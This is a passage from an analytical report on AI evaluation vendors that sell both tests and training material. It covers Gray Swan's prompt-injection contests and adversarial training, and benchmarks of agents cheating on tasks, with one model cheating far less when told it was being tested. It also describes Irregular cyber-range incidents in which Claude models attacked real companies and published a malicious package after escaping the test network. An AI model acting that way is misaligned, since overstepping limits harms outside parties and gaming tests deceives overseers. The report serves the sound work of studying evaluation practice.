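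Patronus first sold testing mainly to businesses and now sells training environments to labs. It is better evidence of an evaluator moving to a richer market than of one selling both evaluation and training material. There may have been some overlap, because Patronus told The Next Web that its real rivals were the labs' internal evaluation teams, which suggests that labs also use its simulations for testing. The clearest loss is that businesses can no longer buy the evaluation platform that Patronus was set up to sell them.

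### Data sellers that publish tests

Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor made their names supplying human-labelled training data and then moved into reinforcement learning (RL) environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that such companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can put many people on a project quickly. Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments, according to Shao.

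A public test is good advertising for a data seller because it shows labs where their models fail, and that the seller's experts can write tasks hard enough to expose the failure. The data companies Scale AI, Mercor and Labelbox are all building leaderboards or other tests, according to Sacra's *Benchmark Proliferation Threatens AfterQuery*. Sacra worries that once every serious data company has a leaderboard, having one will no longer help any of them stand out.

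Mercor publishes samples and the scoring software for APEX-Agents, its test of long tasks in professional services, but keeps the full task set private "so that models can't be trained on it", according to the FAQ in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. In the same FAQ, Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks in over 30 fields, written by "the same expert network".

In a January 2026 experiment, Mercor gave Applied Compute, a company that trains models, 874 tasks set in 50 simulated workplaces (Mercor, 2026). None of the tasks or workplaces appeared in the 480-task APEX-Agents benchmark. Applied Compute trained a model on them with reinforcement learning, partly to find out whether the gains would carry over to the benchmark's hardest tasks. Keeping the two sets separate is a real safeguard against copying, and it is better documented than the one Foody offered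 for his later results in corporate law. But Mercor separates the tasks but not the people who write them. It also has a commercial reason to keep the two sets similar, because a higher APEX-Agents score after training is the best advertisement for its data.

Mercor also markets its evaluations and training data together. Beside its leaderboard, it invites visitors to "work with the team behind APEX" on custom evaluations or training data. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Foody described building tests and environments, measuring frontier models and using the results to improve them as parts of one job. He also called Mercor the primary supplier of agent training data to the leading labs, so its leaderboard ranks its own customers' products.

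Mercor's arrangements are not evidence that other companies' arrangements are sound. A reader of a Scale AI leaderboard, or of any test from Surge AI, would need to know which tasks are private, who wrote them, and whether the people selling training data can see them. The reader would learn only the first of these from a promise to keep the test set private.

### Why training material sells more steadily

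A good test is valuable partly because it stays the same. Developers and customers want to compare this year's model with last year's, so a benchmark can go a long time without new tasks, and one set of tasks can rank every model on the market. Outside testing also tends to happen around releases, when a lab needs results for its system card. Labs have to replace training tasks much sooner, because they need harder ones as their models improve.

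Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep pushing frontier models, which he calls the "Moore's law of environments". This is demanding for the seller, but it also means that satisfied customers come back. Foody's figure of up to 50,000 tasks a month for some labs implies similar repeat business on a much larger scale.

As a rough comparison, Halluminate's 88 benchmark tasks would sell for $176,000 at $2,000 each, the top of the usual range, while a training contract can bring in more than $1 million per quarter, and the lab may renew it. Halluminate's tasks are unusually elaborate, and at the rare price of $20,000 each they would sell for about $1.8 million, but that would be a one-time sale.

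An evaluator could still build a steady income from testing, because labs test their models throughout development and businesses that run AI agents need to check them again after every update. Fleet's testing product is meant for those businesses. But a company that already has the experts, the simulated software and the graders can often earn more by selling them for training, and investors are likely to notice. Patronus's history fits this explanation, although only its private accounts could show how much more it earns from environments than it did from its old platform.

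### Whether the demand will last

Labs could stop buying, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they had been building more in-house. This is sensible because a lab that builds its own environments avoids the supplier's profit margin and doesn't reveal what it's training its models to do. In some fields, especially AI research, the lab's own staff are the experts. Kannappan answered in his VentureBeat interview that labs want to improve agents in too many fields, from finance to energy, for any one company to handle all the work.

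Prices could fall even if labs keep buying. A blogger who writes as andersonbcdefg compares environment builders to the low-paid workers who wrote and ranked chatbot answers until models could do much of that work. Once a model has a skill, it can produce practice data for that skill cheaply, and the environment used to train it loses most of its value. The blogger also expects a glut because AI coding tools make it easy to copy websites, the obvious ones have already been copied, and Prime Intellect and others give environments away. The blogger sees recruiting and managing experts, as Mercor and Surge AI do, as the more durable business, though it could also collapse quickly.

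So far, the reported revenues suggest the opposite. Fleet and Halluminate grew quickly while free environments were available and labs were building their own. But revenue can rise while prices fall if labs buy enough extra tasks, and there is no public price series after Barber and Denain's interviews. Halluminate's success could even be a bad sign for its rivals, because if nine people can supply four of the five largest closed American labs, others can probably enter the market too. Even Patronus's lead investors concede that many vendors will be able to build narrow environments by hand in the short term (Inbar and Levine, 2026, *Simulating the Digital World*). They are betting on Patronus's plan to have models generate the environments, which would presumably make ordinary ones even cheaper.

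If complexity doubles every six to eight months, as Wu estimates, an environment will need to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. The seller's margin will shrink unless that complexity becomes cheaper to produce or labs pay much more for each environment.

Buggy copies of office software would probably lose their value first. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many useless environments were already on sale. Tasks that take rare knowledge to write and have graders that a model can't easily fool should hold their price for longer. Experienced evaluators are unusually well placed to make such tasks, so they might still have reason to sell even if prices fell in the rest of the market.

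## Attack data and automated attackers sold for robustness training

Gray Swan supplies attacks on AI models, including the prompt injections OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University founded the company. Since September 2024 it has run the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Gray Swan uses these attacks to train an automated attacker called Shade. Labs get scores from the Arena and Shade to publish in their system cards, and sometimes also get the attacks, which could serve as training material.

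### From contest entry to product

*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement of a $40 million funding round, says that the Arena has generated more than a million attack records. Gray Swan uses them to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal, which monitors AI systems in use and blocks dangerous behaviour.

Gray Swan makes two offers to labs on its page for model builders, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. It offers labs about to release a model independent evaluation and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". It offers labs' safety teams "a continuous stream of adversarial findings" for post-training and designing safeguards. Customers who pay for private red-teaming also get transcripts and "raw attempt data", which a lab could turn into training examples with little extra work.

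Gray Swan also offers "weight-level safety training" to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This training is meant to make a model's safeguards harder to remove after release. With this service, Gray Swan helps train the model as well as supplying training material. The page is good evidence of what Gray Swan sells, but not of what any particular lab has bought.

### The contests and what labs received

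The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored a month-long contest in March and April 2025 in which people attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios, which gave agents simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, a medical clerk agent could look up 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's information. The agents ran on 22 models, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

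Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation. Automated graders judged the entries first, and experts from the British institute could settle appeals. The prizes totaled $171,800. Sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped Gray Swan raise the prize money, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

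Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran them on 19 models. Most models, including two that hadn't been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers couldn't tune their models to the known attacks. The paper's main text doesn't state whether the sponsoring labs received any of the attacks.

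A later contest on prompt injection is better documented. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the contestant write one piece of the material the agent would read. To succeed, the contestant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing what had happened. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

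Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The researchers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally protect some of these models.

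Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who keeps trying could succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker making 200 attempts would have a 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the risk varies a lot by scenario. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

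After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the complete attack data on the lab's own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American government institutes the full dataset. The stated purpose was "to support robustness research". The paper's main text doesn't specify whether labs may train on the data, but they probably may, since making a model more robust usually involves training it.

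Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the co-authors of the paper, which compares their employers' models with those of competitors.

The developer Reflection AI is more explicit about why it sponsors contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Reflection is co-sponsoring Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest partly to "promote improvements to future models and safeguards". It is therefore well documented that labs fund prizes and receive attacks, and it is reasonable to infer that they train on those attacks. Gray Swan's earnings from the arrangement are less clear, because the prize money goes to contestants and any fee the company charges for running a contest is private.

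### How adversarial training works

A successful contest entry already contains most of what a developer needs for a training example: a task, an attack, a grader and a record of the model's mistake. Adversarial training turns these into resistance roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects attacks that worked on the model, each with the user's original request and the action the model wrongly took.
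2. For each one, the developer writes or generates a better response. If a web page contains a hidden instruction, the better response usually completes the user's task and ignores the instruction.
3. The developer trains the model to prefer the better response. It can use supervised fine-tuning on good responses alone, or show the model good and bad responses in pairs. With reinforcement learning, the model faces the attack repeatedly and earns a reward for finishing the task without obeying the attacker.
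4. The developer mixes in ordinary tasks. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests or to ignore instructions that the user did want it to follow.
5. People or an automated attacker look for new attacks on the updated model, and the process starts again.

The usual mathematical statement of the goal is to choose the weights θ that minimise

average over tasks x of [ max over attacks a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

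Here, A is the set of all possible attacks, and the loss L is high when an attack works. The developer wants the worst attack on each task to do as little harm as possible. Nobody can search every possible message to find it, so developers train against the best attacks they have instead. The quality of the search for attacks therefore limits how well the training works.

A lab would want both the Arena and Shade because the Arena's contestants find new kinds of attack, while Shade, an automated attacker, can quickly produce many variations and try them on each new version of a model. Gray Swan advertises that it adapts Shade to the customer's policies and compares successive versions of a model.

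### Attackers who adapt

A model that resists every attack in its training data may have learned something general about whom to obey, or it may only have learned to recognise those attacks. A test that reuses them can't distinguish between the two, because those attacks weren't adapted to the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested published defences against attackers who could adapt their approach. They ran a contest with ten models and five defences, using tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Competitors wrote hidden instructions and got automatic feedback on whether the agent had carried them out. The shortest successful prompt in each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep attacking a defence after someone had broken it. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack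 success rates of 0%.

The prompt injection contest included Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections. It learned this through preference training, which uses pairs of good and bad responses. Contestants broke it too, and open-weight models as a group, including SecAlign, were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. The special training may still have made SecAlign more robust, since the contest didn't compare it with a version without this training.

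Models may also resist attacks best in familiar settings. Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 4.82% for agents using other software tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this may be because they based the coding scenarios on real transcripts, which could resemble the models' safety training. But the scenarios differed in other ways, and contestants didn't spread their efforts evenly.

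Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. If the models had only a few weaknesses, new successes would probably have become rarer as contestants used them up. The steady rate doesn't prove that the number of weaknesses is unlimited, because many successes reused an earlier idea. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

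Models have become harder to attack. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that in 2024 clever red-teamers could usually break even the strongest models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that labs had since made their models much more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time on a set of known attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time on the same set. Google changed much else between the two models, so the difference can't be credited to training on attacks alone.

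No developer has built a model that resists every attack. In a contest that ended on November 27, 2026, the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates aren't comparable with those from earlier contests, because the scenarios and contestants were different. The results suggest that labs will keep needing new attacks, which benefits companies that sell them.

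### Gray Swan's results in system cards

According to Link, 11 recent system cards had cited Gray Swan by May 2026, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a reassuring example because OpenAI reported Gray Swan's results separately from its own training against GPT-Red. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes results from Shade and the prompt injection contests, which Reflection also helps to fund.

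Anthropic used three of Gray Swan's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Gray Swan*, an online profile that summarizes the evaluation second-hand. One test used 19 scenarios from the ART benchmark. Mythos Preview had the lowest attack success rates on ART. The other two tests used Shade to attack the model in coding and in computer use, and the coding attacker had up to 200 attempts to refine its approach.

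During that work, Gray Swan and Anthropic found errors in the benchmark's grading and corrected them together, and the published numbers use the corrected grading. The joint correction probably improved accuracy, since the lab that runs a model has detailed logs that can expose grading mistakes. Anthropic also disclosed the change.

The search for grading errors may be one-sided. A lab has an obvious reason to challenge a grader that wrongly marks its model as broken, and much less reason to look for successful attacks that the grader missed. Correcting only the first kind of error would make the model look safer than it is, even if every correction is right. Publishing the scores before and after the change would show how much it mattered. So would a review of a random sample of passes and failures by the UK institute, which helps maintain the benchmark. The joint correction shows that the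 evaluator and the lab worked together on the number that the lab published, but it isn't evidence that Gray Swan softened its findings.

### Prizes, protection products and a board seat

Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for the autumn 2026 contest. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for frontier labs, sometimes using models without their usual safeguards, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders can compare models in the public contests but can't see everything Gray Swan has found for its customers.

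Cygnal gives Gray Swan an opposing incentive. Businesses have more reason to buy protection if they think AI agents are easy to hijack, so alarming results can help sell it. Gray Swan has more than 20 customers across frontier labs and other large companies, according to Link, and the data company Snowflake has built Gray Swan's protection into its platform. An evaluator with this mix of customers has reasons both to please labs and to emphasise how vulnerable their models are, and there is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out.

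Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee the following month. A director with such an interest would normally declare it and stay out of decisions about buying from his own company. It's harder to separate the roles when the committee reviews a release, because Gray Swan's test results may be part of the evidence.

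Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they test or depend on it financially or operationally. Although Anthropic was explaining its work with METR and other evaluators, the standard is useful here too. Having many customers makes it easier for Gray Swan to meet the financial part, but outsiders can't tell whether it does without knowing how much of its revenue comes from each lab.

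### Ranking possible customers

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. It opened with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, and the company says it publishes every result and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. Gray Swan draws jailbreaks and prompt injections from its public contests.

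The tracker's best-known test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

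All three companies use Gray Swan to test their models before release, so its customers appear at both ends of the table. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that companies simply pay for good rankings, because a ranking can't please every customer at once, and a bias could be much smaller than the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, provides a partial check on Gray Swan's ranking. It compares the cost of getting four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. OpenAI also did better than Google in Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, which used newer models. Attacks had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini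 4 Neon. Because the two organisations ranked OpenAI above Google using different methods, Gray Swan's business ties are less likely to explain the result.

The cheating scores need more caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the rate of the earlier Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low score on Gray Swan's test could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests, even if Gray Swan runs the test honestly.

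Gray Swan's own products also appear in the tracker. A December 2 update added prompt injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after one of the company's products. The ordinary Nemotron model had been the easiest to break in the November contest. Comparing protected and unprotected versions is useful to buyers, but Gray Swan wrote and ran the test and had a product to promote. The same update credited Meta on the cheating benchmark, so Meta, whose models Gray Swan also tests, presumably contributed to it in some way.

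The tracker's methodology includes an independence policy. To address the ties described here, such a policy would need to cover paying customers, contest sponsors and Gray Swan's own products, and require disclosure of which apply to each result.

### The case for supplying attacks

If a tester finds a working attack and withholds it from the developer, the model stays vulnerable to it. Keeping the attack secret offers little protection, because someone else may find it, and in a public contest at least one contestant already knows it. Companies that test computer networks report the vulnerabilities they find for the same reason. An AI lab that paid only for a score would know that its model was vulnerable but not how to fix it.

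The attacks are also hard to replace with public data. In his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), Gray Swan researcher Andy Zou calls the contest records "super valuable data" that no fixed benchmark contains, and argues that fixed benchmarks give developers a false sense of security. Zou has a commercial interest in this view, but CAISI, the American government institute, largely shares it. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that security tests must keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each defence. CAISI plans to use the contest data to improve its own tests.

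This argument favours wider sharing than Gray Swan described in its prompt injection contest. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, whereas attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Successful attacks on the strongest model were so the most useful warning for other labs. But each lab received data only on its own models and on open-weight ones. Unless Gray Swan also passed on the results of its reruns, Anthropic's competitors didn't get the attacks most likely to work on their models.

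The restriction prevents competitors from getting working attacks on Claude and limits the number of copies that could leak. It also lets Gray Swan test each lab's models with attacks that lab hasn't seen. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen, and none of them worked on a closed model.

The need to share attacks doesn't by itself justify charging for them as training material, since a testing fee could include a full report of every successful attack. But somebody has to pay for finding the attacks, and finding them is getting harder. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan advertises a network of more than 23,000 red-teamers in *Test Safety at Scale*, but only 4,508 people took part in the November 2026 contest, and 1,179 of them broke a model.

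Regular contests let an evaluation company share the attacks from one round for training and test labs on new scenarios in the next. Gray Swan ran six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Attacks in a new round may still have a familiar style, because a few skilled people have a large influence on the results. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, four of the five most widely successful attack templates each came from a single contestant.

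## Cyber ranges used for testing and for training

The Israeli company Irregular simulated a medium-sized business for one of its evaluations of frontier models. The model has to help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a production database. It must explore the network, find and use private keys, extract the data and avoid detection, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an August 2026 account of what later went wrong with the test. A lab can use a cyber range like this to test how well a model hacks, and also to train a model to hack or to defend a network.

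### What a vendor supplies

A range consists of a network, a scenario, targets, a scoring program and logs. The network is a group of simulated machines with their own software, accounts and files. The scenario gives the model a role and a goal, and should specify which systems it may attack. The designers deliberately build weaknesses into the targets so that there is at least one route to the goal. The logs record what the model typed, what the machines returned and, often, the model's written reasoning.

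Irregular hides a random string, the "flag", somewhere in the network and counts a run as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or its answer, so no expert has to judge the attempt. Irregular sorts its challenges into five levels of difficulty, from tasks that only check whether a model can follow simple instructions to tasks that would be hard for a leading specialist. Some challenges test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or evading monitoring software. The network simulations test whether a model can combine skills and change its plan as it learns more about its surroundings.

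SpecterOps, a security company that attacks clients' networks to find their weaknesses, also supplies ranges. Its 2026 datasheet, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom scenarios, and hosting for many copies of a range at once. The attack routes come from its staff's work for clients. Each scenario has fixed boundaries and at least one known solution, and a customer can run the whole attack or focus on one obstacle. SpecterOps also sells expert help interpreting the results. In a testimonial, the UK AI Security Institute calls the company's ranges "foundational" to its research on multi-step cyberattacks.

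Every use SpecterOps offers for AI models is a form of testing. Governments can check whether a model threatens national security, and AI companies can assess a model's safety or compare its performance with human hackers'. The only training described in the datasheet is for human security teams. A lab could probably still train a model on such a range, because the range's known solutions and many simultaneous copies are useful for reinforcement learning. There is no public evidence that SpecterOps sells training material to labs, though its contracts aren't public. It calls its ranges a neutral proving ground, and selling training material to labs would make that claim harder to defend.

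### What changes when a lab trains on a range

When a range awards points only for a flag at the end of a long attack, the test result is clear. The score is a poor training signal, though, because a model that completes nine of ten steps gets zero, the same as one that completes none. A vendor that wanted to sell the range for training would need to add intermediate scores, for instance for each machine the model enters.

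Long attacks are also expensive to repeat. Some of Anthropic's runs in one partner's ranges lasted 10 to 34 hours. At that length, a group of eight attempts would take 80 to 272 hours of model work before the training algorithm could compare them. Labs can run the attempts in parallel, but they still have to pay for the total hours.

Training takes far more scenarios than the dozens that may be plenty for a test. Bugcrowd, a company that organises outside hackers to find flaws in its clients' software, advertises more than 100,000 environments in *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*. In these, agents find, exploit and patch flaws in real software, with "objective reward signals at every step". Most seem to be single programs in containers, which are much simpler than a company network. Bugcrowd offers the environments both for training agents and for measuring where they succeed.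 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that providers of large language models were already using the product, though Bugcrowd doesn't name the buyers on its product page. Bugcrowd built it on technology from Mayhem Security, a company it had bought the previous November.

A lab that buys a cyber range to improve a model's defence can also use it to improve the model's attacks, which is a problem for anyone selling ranges to make models safer. In *Augmenting Cybersecurity Capabilities with Adversarial RL*, a Stanford course project, Wu and Ho used reinforcement learning to train both attacking and defending agents in a realistic range, though only with a small open model.

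If a vendor sold a challenge to a lab for training, it could also no longer use that challenge as an unseen test of the lab's models. Irregular develops most of its challenges in-house so that models haven't seen them during training, and calls them "pristine".

### Irregular's customers and its claim about training

Irregular began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Its founders are Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer. In September 2025 they announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia and Redpoint.

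By then Irregular had "millions in annual revenue" and close ties to the largest labs, according to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Researchers at Google DeepMind had used its platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks, and Irregular had written a white paper with Anthropic on protecting models and data while a model is running. It also worked with the UK government on testing models' hacking abilities. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired Irregular to stress-test their models and recommend ways to prevent bad behaviour.

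The evidence that Irregular helps to train models is one sentence from Nevo. He told Globes (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026) that the company was enhancing models' defensive capabilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". He didn't say what the company supplied, to whom, or whether it charged separately.

No published contract, product page or system card shows Irregular supplying a lab with training material, and the company's description of its platform covers only testing. Nevo may have meant that Irregular delivers reinforcement learning environments, hands over logs of a model's failures, or advises the lab's own trainers. Advice would hardly count as training material, and logs might just be part of a testing report. The only public evidence that Irregular sells labs training material as well as testing is therefore its co-founder's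 vague statement.

Nevo also said in the interview that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients". This is a little odd, because Irregular had said a year earlier that it was working "side by side" with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Kovacs, *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*). Perhaps the earlier work was unpaid, or small. Outsiders can't tell which labs were paying Irregular and when, even though it is a prominent company.

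### Open internet connections in a closed test

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an OpenAI evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular was not involved, but the disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had ended in real attacks. All six took place in or through Irregular's test environment.

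Each run was a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said neither company had noticed the problem. The models involved behaved differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database of real users. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
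- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times and broke into a third party's system. The incident required both Anthropic's software fault and Irregular's mistake of leaving its environment open.

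Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, though not all of those runs used Irregular's ranges. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It says that testing before a release usually involves at least thousands of simulations, so at that rate most releases would pass without an incident. The same rate would be much more worrying in training, where a run with a million attempts could produce up to 100 incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from its reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as severe as the four. The danger in training is therefore an extrapolation from tests, and no such incident in training is known at Anthropic.

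The internet connection may also have affected the test results. A connected model can download tools, look up techniques, or waste hours on the wrong target, so its score doesn't measure quite what the lab thought it did.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and found the first three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations on July 27. The two it reached hadn't detected the intrusions. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI then described a case where its model had also attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name.

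Meta confirmed an incident in the same week as OpenAI. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said that all four labs' cases came from the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

| Lab | How it learned of the problem | When the public learned |
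|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 23–24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | First week of August |
| Google | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | September 18 |

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, published on August 7, Martin (2026) reported asking the company whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". If Irregular's later account is right, it had already told Google by then.

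Irregular's own report, published later in August, had the same gap. The company said it had timed publication "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", but Google didn't comment publicly until September. Elsewhere in the report, the company said more cautiously that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". Anyone who relied on the first statement would have concluded that the list of affected labs was complete.

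The report also made the failure look narrower than it was. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the malicious employee, in which its engineers had picked a company name that matched a little-known real domain. But Anthropic had already said that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The open connection was the cause common to all these cases. The badly chosen name can explain why one model attacked the company with that name, but not why another published a package in a public repository.

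Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. He said a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also noted that Irregular offered different explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the chance that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. One of Irregular's proposed remedies, checking names again before each run, directly addresses only the last. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward said. The Record also pointed out that Irregular's report didn't give the total number of incidents.

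Irregular had some reason to be cautious, because its customers needed time to examine their own logs and early details could have exposed organisations that hadn't yet fixed their weaknesses. It disabled the affected test, said it had made sure affected parties were notified, and promised a white paper on containment. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Nevo conceded that more research was needed to prevent damage. In November, Lahav gave a plainer explanation than the August report had. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, which summarises a Bloomberg interview, reports that the isolation controls hadn't been configured and that Irregular fixed them on the day it found out.

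None of these reasons required Irregular to withhold the number of affected customers, which it could have given without naming them.

### What the incidents reveal about shared suppliers

All of these incidents happened during evaluations, and a company that sold only tests could have made the same mistake. The incidents therefore don't show that selling training material corrupts testing. It is also unclear whether Irregular sells training material.

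Organisations without Irregular's commercial interests had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI failed to contain its own models in the Hugging Face case. The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and some went beyond the test. According to OpenAI, the institute counted 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. The institute had specified which networks the models could attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet.

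The institute handled disclosure better than Irregular did. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The Record notes that it then published the number of incidents, the models involved and the detection times, and committed to an independent review. It may have done better partly because, as a public body, it has no customers to keep. It also had the advantage of reporting on its own test rather than one run for four competing companies.

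The Irregular case shows how far one supplier's error can spread. Four rival labs relied on the company, and a single kind of misconfiguration affected all of them. An error in Irregular's scoring program could spread the same way, and it would be harder to spot because no outside company would get hacked. Labs that compare results might even take their agreement as confirmation.

Irregular says its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and that speed probably made errors harder to catch. Ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms constantly because the model is supposed to carry out attacks, and the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before it started selling tests.

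The disclosures provide weak evidence of a different kind of commercial influence. Irregular said it had waited for its customers out of respect for their processes, so the labs influenced when the public learned of a failure that had harmed outsiders. Testing fees alone are enough to explain that deference. If Irregular also earned money from training, it would have had more to lose by embarrassing a customer, but no public evidence shows whether this affected its decision to wait.

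### Why the customers stayed

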